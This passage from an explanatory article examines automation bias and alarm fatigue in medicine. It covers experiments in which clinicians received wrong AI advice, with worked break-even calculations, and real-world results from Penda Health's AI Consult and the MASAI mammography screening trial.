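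Not everyone agrees about which alarms to silence. Another hospital gave accelerated ventricular rhythm the most urgent sound to make sure nurses looked at it. Anaesthesia staff in Zurich suggested silencing low-priority alarms, which on their monitors mostly concern technical problems. But at UCSF, a silent "Artifact" message could be the first sign of a poor signal, and if the poor signal continued, the monitor would stop checking for lethal rhythms.

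Hospitals can make important on-screen alerts harder to dismiss. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested an alert against prescribing the same antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, with the blood thinner warfarin. An almost unavoidable block led doctors to drop the combination 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the block also delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, and the researchers stopped the trial early. UCSF's worry about blocking unusual doses was therefore reasonable, although a block set at ten times the normal dose would have affected far fewer patients and still stopped the 38½ tablets.

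Evidence that any of these measures saves lives is scarce. The AACN's guidance for nurses, *Managing Alarms in Acute Care Across the Life Span*, describes the evidence for reducing alarms as limited and bases its advice mainly on expert opinion and local improvement projects. Evidence is scarce partly because life-threatening events are rare. In the UCSF study, six patients in a month had a sustained, life-threatening ventricular tachycardia. Suppose staff respond too late to one in ten such patients, and a new alarm policy would halve that rate. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the improvement would need about 430 of these patients under each policy, and enrolling them from UCSF's 77 beds would take about 12 years.

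## How often do clinicians follow a wrong recommendation in experiments?

Good decision aids rarely give wrong recommendations, so researchers who study how clinicians respond to errors usually plant them in the advice. They use cases whose correct answers they know and record what clinicians decide.

These experiments leave little doubt that wrong advice makes clinicians' decisions worse, but how often it does so is much less clear. Published figures range from a few per cent of decisions to most of them, partly because researchers count different things and divide by different totals.

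### How a planted-error experiment works

Suppose researchers have 100 X-rays and know which show a fracture. Doctors read some with correct advice, some with wrong advice, and some with none. The researchers then calculate the share of X-rays that doctors read correctly with correct advice (C), with wrong advice (W), and unaided (U).

The unaided readings matter because the gap between C and W combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. Suppose C is 90% and W is 50%. If doctors working alone are right 85% of the time, wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 35 points and right advice raises it by only 5. If they are right 55% of the time, wrong advice lowers it by 5 points and right advice raises it by 35. Without unaided readings, researchers can't tell these cases apart.

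Researchers can measure U by having the same clinicians read the same cases twice, several weeks apart so that they forget them, or by withholding the advice at random. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians chose treatments for written cases of sepsis, with AI advice on all but one case each. Without advice, they chose the best treatment, as rated beforehand by five experts, in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). As a group, the unaided physicians chose nearly eight different treatments per case on average, so a "wrong" decision here means disagreeing with the panel, which is a less definite error than missing a fracture.

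Researchers also need a rule for deciding who followed the advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainees reading breast images, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as following it. But some trainees might have given the same wrong answer on their own. A stricter measure counts only "negative consultations", in which a clinician answers correctly without help and then changes to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

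### Early experiments and the 26% figure

Some of the first medical experiments used computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Alberdi and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers the software's output with 60 sets of mammograms, chosen so that the software was wrong about an unusually large share of the cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same films without the software and found more of the cancers. The difference was greatest for cancers the software failed to mark correctly.

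In *Automation bias: Empirical results assessing influencing factors* (2014), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt simulated prescribing by giving 26 British GPs 20 written cases. For each case, the GPs prescribed a drug, saw advice, and could then change the prescription. The advice was wrong in six of the cases. Correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3% after the advice, but in 5.2% of all cases, or about one in six of those with wrong advice, a GP switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

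Articles about automation bias often cite a 26% rise in wrong decisions when the software is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) credit the figure to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, but it appears to come from a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. The increase is relative, so if clinicians are wrong in 20% of cases on their own, it takes them to 25.2%. It does not mean that they follow 26% of wrong recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues also cite the 2012 review for a 6% to 11% rate of negative consultations, from studies that mostly involved tasks other than reading images.

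### Radiologists given the wrong category

The best-known recent experiment produced a far larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next about a finding. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

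| Readers | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. Experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then it offered limited protection. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They still gave the wrong category more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong.

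The inexperienced readers were also swayed more when the supposed AI rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In practice, errors in this direction would lead to unnecessary further tests.

Every reading in the experiment came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how these radiologists would have rated the mammograms alone. Part of the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% may therefore come from right suggestions raising the first figure, rather than wrong ones lowering the second. The result for very experienced readers comes from only five people and about 60 readings with wrong advice.

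### When does an imperfect aid still help?

Even an aid that badly misleads people when it is wrong can be worth having if it is wrong seldom enough. If the aid is right in a share *p* of cases, then:

average accuracy with the aid = *p* × C + (1 − *p*) × W

The aid helps when this is greater than U, which rearranges to:

*p* > (U − W) ÷ (C − W)

Dratsch and colleagues' figures for inexperienced readers supply C and W. Their experiment has no unaided condition to supply U, so the 70% here is an assumption:

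(70 − 19.8) ÷ (79.7 − 19.8) = 50.2 ÷ 59.9 ≈ 84%

An aid would have to be right about 84% of the time before these readers did better with it than without it. The simulated aid was right in 28 of 40 test cases, or 70%. At that rate the readers would average 61.7%, about eight points lower than when working alone. With an aid that was right 95% of the time, they would average 76.7%, about seven points higher than when working alone.

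The answer depends heavily on the assumed value of U:

| Assumed unaided accuracy | Break-even, inexperienced readers | Break-even, very experienced readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 67% | 39% |
| 70% | 84% | 67% |
| 75% | 92% | 80% |
| 80% | No aid would help | 94% |

Wrong advice misleads very experienced readers less, so they can tolerate a less accurate aid than inexperienced readers with the same unaided accuracy. But very experienced readers are probably also more accurate unaided. If they are right 80% of the time alone and inexperienced readers are right 70% of the time, the very experienced readers need a more accurate aid, because correct advice can improve their results only a little.

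The formula weights all errors equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. It also assumes that the cases the aid gets wrong are no harder than the rest. If the aid mostly fails on cases that the readers would have got wrong anyway, its errors do less harm and the true break-even point is lower.

### Experiments that measured unaided performance

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. The software itself had placed at least one false mark on ten of the scans, usually on a harmless loop or widening of a vessel, and only correct marks on the other ten. The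 researchers told the radiologists to look at the software's marks before the plain images.

The table gives how often readers rated a falsely marked spot "certainly not" an aneurysm. Each group of three readers rated ten such spots.

| Readers | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (3) | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced (3) | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced (3) | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

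The false marks also led the inexperienced readers to recommend follow-up MRI scans more often, 21 times with the software compared with 9 times without it. The very experienced readers' ratings and recommendations did not change significantly.

The same software helped the inexperienced readers find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, though in a study this small the fall could be chance. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% and specificity stayed at 79%. Readers at every level were also faster with the software, and the average time per scan fell from 179 seconds to 136.

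Three people are too few to establish that very experienced radiologists are immune to wrong recommendations. Dratsch and colleagues' result suggests that they aren't, at least on other tasks. The tasks may explain part of the difference. An expert can look at a marked vessel and recognise a harmless loop, but choosing a BI-RADS category involves more judgement, so a suggestion can sway it more easily.

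Kim and colleagues tested false marks but not aneurysms that the software had missed. Many of their readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about misses. An eye-tracking study of mammography did test misses, which invite omission errors. Adnan Taib of the University of Nottingham led the study, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* Sánchez reports that ten readers from the National Health Service's breast-screening programme read 60 examinations with and without AI. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the examinations and marked something harmless in another 14.

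For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided (about ten of the 14 cancers) and 39% with the AI (five or six). Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes unaided sensitivity as 32% higher, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 80% in relative terms. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract apparently about the same experiment, links the drop in performance to missed cancers. False marks mainly changed how long the readers' eyes rested on the image, by only about two hundredths of a second.

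Wrong advice has also lowered clinicians' accuracy outside radiology, though by less. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with inaccurate AI predictions. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 47–75% and 36–65%.

### Experience, and the cost of resisting

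Experienced clinicians change their minds less often when an AI disagrees with them. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), a study of eye disease, trainees changed 75.4% of their preliminary decisions when the AI's top prediction differed, while experts changed 42.6%. Of the cases in which clinicians kept their original answer, 19.5% were errors that the AI could have corrected, and only 3.5% were correct answers kept despite a wrong suggestion.

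*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found something similar with an AI whose advice had not been deliberately made wrong. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. Professors accepted the AI's answer in 65.8% of these disagreements, while senior trainees accepted it in 84.0%. But the professors' final diagnosis was wrong in 15 of the 26 cases in which they rejected the AI's answer. Researchers can't detect this kind of under-reliance in an experiment that includes only wrong advice.

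The ear study also shows how much the choice of denominator matters. With the AI's advice, clinicians corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so a wrong recommendation can't explain the change. In the other 13, the AI was wrong and the clinician switched from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one.

Clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in 13 of 1,300 assessments, so this AI did that harm 1% of the time. Measuring how vulnerable clinicians were when the AI was wrong requires counting only the cases in which they were initially right and the AI was wrong. There were at most 46 of these, made up of the 13 and up to 33 in which the clinician rejected the AI's advice and ended up right. Clinicians therefore gave up a correct diagnosis in at least 28% of such cases.

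### Working against the clock

Rosbach and colleagues tested whether time pressure makes clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. They asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The estimate matters because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumour cells, and the threshold for the method in this experiment was 25%. The specialists first made their estimates alone, and at least two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

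Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI that was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, a specialist who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side, which gives the study's automation bias rate of 7%.

As in the ear study, this is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong on a quarter of the images, a hypothetical figure, those 38 assessments would be 27% of the ones with wrong advice.

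The specialists' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI. But with its help, 29 estimates moved across the threshold to the correct side and 38 moved to the wrong side. An aid can therefore reduce the average error in estimates while making the decisions based on them worse.

Some of the 67 moves may have had nothing to do with the AI. A specialist who estimates 24% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later. Repeating the unaided estimates in a third round would have shown how often this happens.

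Negative consultations were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in 280 assessments each. In these cases, specialists' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. But with so few cases and so much variation among them, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Better evidence that time pressure matters comes from all 560 assessments. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats each final estimate as a weighted mix of the specialist's own earlier estimate and the AI's:

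final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

If a specialist estimates 20% alone and then sees an AI estimate of 40%, the model, without its constant, predicts a final answer of 28.6%. That crosses the threshold even though the specialist did not fully adopt the AI's estimate. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the specialist's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate measure of reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, also rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

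More experienced specialists relied on the AI less. The difference between those with under five years' experience and those with more than 15 was about 0.18 on the same scale. Specialists relied on the AI more in cases where they felt more confident in their AI-assisted answer, so their confidence did not show that they had judged the case independently.

A ten-second countdown only roughly imitates the time pressure in a busy laboratory. That pressure comes from a backlog of unread slides, so a pathologist can spend longer on a difficult case by hurrying through an easy one.

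### Physicians trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

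Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received altered ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with altered ones.

The 14-point loss probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the altered group's cases came with good advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the loss in the three with wrong advice was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger still.

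The estimate is imprecise because each group had only 22 physicians. If every case score were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two raw averages would be about six points either way. The real margin is probably wider because the six scores from each physician tend to be similar.

The trial shows that the course didn't make these physicians immune to wrong recommendations. It can't show whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group. The 14-point difference is between C and a mixture of C and W, and U is again unknown because no group worked without advice.

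### A treatment classifier that was always useless

In most of these experiments, clinicians never find out whether the advice was right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians whether the patient recovered after each decision. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease, choosing for each one whether to give a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were uninformative, because both groups recovered at the same rates.

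In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked. Of the patients who got it, 70% recovered, compared with 20% of those who didn't. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers counted the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

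| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working drug: patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians' decisions limited the evidence they saw. In the second experiment, they gave the useless drug to about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, and about 16 of those recovered. To discover that the drug did nothing, they needed to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but they had left only about seven untreated. A doctor who believes the label and acts on it therefore sees mostly cases that seem to confirm it.

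Some physicians may also have thought the rating question was about the percentage of treated patients who recovered. That percentage was 70, and the average ratings for patients labelled highly sensitive were close to it in both experiments. Physicians who reported it would have described what they saw accurately, though it wasn't what the researchers wanted to know. This misunderstanding can't explain why the ratings differed between the labels, since treated patients in both groups recovered at the same rate.

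Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible at first. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no medical knowledge of it, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been properly tested. Deferring became harder to justify as the outcomes accumulated. The first group's attitudes to AI had no detectable effect on how many patients they treated. Similarly, Skitka found that students relied on a computer aid even though they underestimated its accuracy.

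### How artificial errors affect the results

| Study | Clinicians | Cases with wrong advice | Origin of the errors | Unaided comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 12 of 40 | Planted | No |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 | 10 of 20 | Real software, selected scans | Yes |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 | About half of 20 images | Real software | Yes |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44, half with wrong advice | 3 of 6 | Planted | No |
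| Vinas and colleagues | 223 | Meaningless labels on all 60 | Planted | No |

The decision aids in these experiments make errors far more often than a hospital would tolerate. This makes the total harm look worse than it would be in practice, but it doesn't necessarily exaggerate how clinicians respond to a single error. People respond less to alarms that are often false, and a radiologist who notices several bad suggestions in 40 may become suspicious of the rest, while one who has seen 500 good suggestions in a row has less reason to check the next. In practice, clinicians might therefore follow a larger share of wrong recommendations than these experiments suggest, though they would see far fewer of them.

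Simulated cases could also bias the results in either direction. A wrong answer harms nobody, so participants may take less care than at work. But Kim and colleagues think their readers examined the scans more thoroughly than usual because they had been told to look for aneurysms. Simulations also leave out some of the pressures of real work. Two of those readers said that fear of being sued would make them feel obliged to follow up a spot the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Measuring the net effect of these differences requires trials in live care.

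The small number of clinicians limits these studies more than the number of decisions. Kim and colleagues collected 360 readings from only nine people, and one unusually cautious reader in a group of three can change that group's result. Vinas and colleagues had the largest sample, but their task was the least realistic.

### Would wrong advice from a colleague do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that results like these show the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor who reads an incorrect diagnosis in a referral letter may also reason less well afterwards, and nobody would call that automation bias. The objection applies to Qazi and colleagues' trial, in which both groups received advice from ChatGPT and differed only in whether that advice contained errors. The trial therefore measured the effect of the errors but could not test whether it mattered that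 they came from an AI.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give clinicians the same wrong advice and vary only its stated source. They would tell one group that it came from an AI and another that it came from a human expert, while a third group worked without advice. If clinicians did worse with the AI label than with the human one, the difference would be due to the automation. If they did equally badly with both, wrong information would be enough to explain the result. The researchers should also vary the stated source of correct advice, since people might follow an AI more often whether it is right or wrong.

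In at least one experiment, described by Sánchez, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post by researchers working on this problem, likewise reports that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. It adds that designers can change an AI system, but nobody can regulate the advice physicians give each other. In earlier work by Vinas and colleagues, internet volunteers showed the same pattern as the physicians, although nobody had told them that the classification came from an AI. But this wasn't a randomised comparison, and the volunteers were not doctors.

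The objection is therefore a strong argument against treating the whole effect as peculiar to machines. It is a weaker argument that the label makes no difference, because "similar" results can hide a modest difference. Suppose physicians are right 50% of the time when wrong advice comes from a colleague and 45% when it comes from an AI. An experiment would need about 1,560 independent decisions under each label to have the usual 80% chance of detecting this difference. Of the studies in the table, only the one with fictitious patients had that many decisions in total.

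Changing the label also tests only explicit advice, but in the eye-tracking study the harm came from cancers that the AI left unmarked. Researchers could run the same test there by telling half the readers that a colleague made the marks, then comparing how many unmarked cancers each half found.

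## What happens to reliance on decision aids in everyday care?

In experiments, researchers choose how often the aid is wrong, and the case usually ends when the clinician answers. In a working clinic, nobody knows which advice is wrong, another patient is waiting, and many patients recover whatever the clinician decides. Whether clinicians take the advice is therefore a separate question from whether patients do better.

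The fullest answers come from Penda Health, a private chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. In 2024 Penda added a language model called AI Consult to its record system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. With the first, clinicians clicked a button for feedback on their notes. The second, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a field such as diagnosis or medication. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

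### Harmful advice that reached the notes

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using the first version of the system.

| What the reviewers found | Encounters | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice in line with local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% |
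| Clinician left the notes unchanged | 917 | 62% |
| Advice contained made-up content, such as a wrongly expanded acronym | 50 | 3.4% |
| Advice was actively harmful | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful advice appeared in the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |
| Aid led the clinician to remove a risk in the original notes completely | 118 | 8.0% |

Harmful advice ended up in the final notes 58% of the time (67 of 115), although clinicians changed their notes in only 38% of all encounters. This suggests that they were no more likely to reject bad advice than good advice, and perhaps less likely. The comparison is rough, because some notes needed no changes and some clinicians may already have written the harmful plan before the aid suggested it. So the 62% of encounters in which clinicians left their notes unchanged is not a rate of under-reliance.

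Checking the advice against local guidelines would have missed at least 101 of the 115 harmful recommendations, because the advice departed from those guidelines in only 14 encounters. A standard treatment can still be wrong for a particular patient, such as one who is pregnant.

The aid removed a risk more often than its harmful advice reached the notes, but these counts don't measure how serious each risk was. They also depend on who reviews the cases. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 random cases, one of which had too little documentation to assess, and found no harmful advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers, neither of which measured injuries to patients, probably applied different standards, or the advice had changed.

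### A trial that counted patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the second version, run from April to July 2025. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the aid and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer could not realistically switch between using the aid and working without it without carrying over what they had learned from it.

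Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A visit counted as a treatment failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had used the aid.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the aid (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). From these raw counts, the odds of failure were about 1.08 times as high with the aid. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the aid. Both results are compatible with no effect, but oddly, they point in opposite directions.

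The likely reason is that the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. Clinics averaged only six or seven officers, so chance could easily put most of a clinic's officers in one group. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with the aid and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the aid, such as sicker patients, the raw totals will make the aid look worse than it is.

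An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

| | Failures with the aid | Failures without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The aid cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most patients in the aid group were at the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjusting for clinic means comparing patients within each clinic. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the aid, which fits this explanation.

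The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is easy to overstate. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR report, describes "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the decrease in the adjusted odds of failure, and the number of failures was slightly higher with the aid.

The researchers planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. Their adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

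### Better notes, similar patients

The officers' notes did improve. The physicians rated 2,000 encounters, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, treatment plan or completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the aid. But the software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may come from the model's wording rather than a change in care. The trial found no detectable difference in antibiotic prescribing for fever, new diagnoses of high blood pressure, or referrals of malnourished children.

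An earlier, non-randomised study by Penda and OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, had a similar result. In it, Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the second version across 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the aid. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the aid said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

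Even if clinicians' decisions do improve, the effect on patients may also be hard to detect. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care clear up by themselves. Correctly diagnosing a cold, for example, changes little, and the benefits of correctly diagnosing high blood pressure can be large but take longer than 14 days to appear.

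### Good advice that clinicians left alone

The trial's reviewers also examined 1,000 of the outputs behind red alerts. They rated 494 definitely safe and appropriate and 424 mostly so, a combined 91.8%. They rated 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the clinician's choice justified in only 284 cases (28.4%).

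Even if all 195 clinicians who fully followed the advice were wrong to do so, 521 of the 805 decisions not to follow it fully would still be unjustified. So the reviewers judged at least about 65% of these decisions to be mistakes. This is strong evidence of under-reliance, but the reviewers worked from written records, and a clinician may have had an unrecorded reason, such as a patient who couldn't afford the test.

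Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. In one case, a four-month-old boy seemed to have a cold, but a yellow alert, which she could have left unopened, recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

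Alarm fatigue may explain some of the neglected advice. In early testing, missing details of the patient's history triggered red alerts too often, so Penda loosened the threshold to try to prevent fatigue. It also found that acknowledging one red alert could trigger another by setting off a new check of half-written notes. Even so, Korom and colleagues report that the share of visits with an initial red response fell only from 45% to 35% during their study. At Njeri's pace, 35% means about two red alerts an hour.

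Radiologists in Sweden have shown a similar reluctance. In a breast-screening study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results:

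| | Flagged only by the AI | Flagged only by one radiologist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women recalled | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22% | 3.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 flags | About 10 | About 5 |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Radiologists recalled women about a third as often when only the AI had flagged them, yet twice as many cancers were found through those flags. Radiologists presumably recalled the most suspicious cases, so the 22% can't be applied to the women they did not recall. Only follow-up can show how many cancers those women had.

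### Letting the software decide who looks

MASAI, another Swedish trial, gave the software a role that did not depend on anyone accepting its advice. Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, the software first gave each examination a risk score. Examinations with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, and those with a high score went to two. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

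About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Of every 100 examinations, then, about 90 were read once and 10 twice, which makes 110 readings instead of the 200 needed to read them all twice. This is a 45% reduction, close to the 44% that the trial measured.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarises.

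| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all these cancers that screening found:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. But screening finds some cancers that would never have caused trouble, and these also raise the calculated sensitivity. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

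ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The estimate is right, but its confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% worse, and they did.

The mammography trial was a much clearer success than the Kenyan trial, probably partly because of how the work was divided. Even if a radiologist distrusts the software, every high-risk examination still gets a second reader, whereas a Kenyan clinical officer who distrusts a red alert gets no benefit from it. The radiologists also had a narrower task. They were looking for breast cancer, and the trial's outcomes directly measured how well they found it, while a clinic visit can involve almost any illness.

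The MASAI trial tested the screening arrangement as a whole, so it can't show how often radiologists followed a wrong mark or looked less carefully after a low score. When only one radiologist reads a scan, no colleague can catch a cancer they miss. The interval-cancer rate shows that the gains made up for any cancers missed in these ways, at least to within the trial's non-inferiority margin.

### Do doctors get worse at working without the aid?

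Bainbridge's worry that operators lose skills they stop using also applies to these aids. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software draws a box around suspected growths on the screen. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

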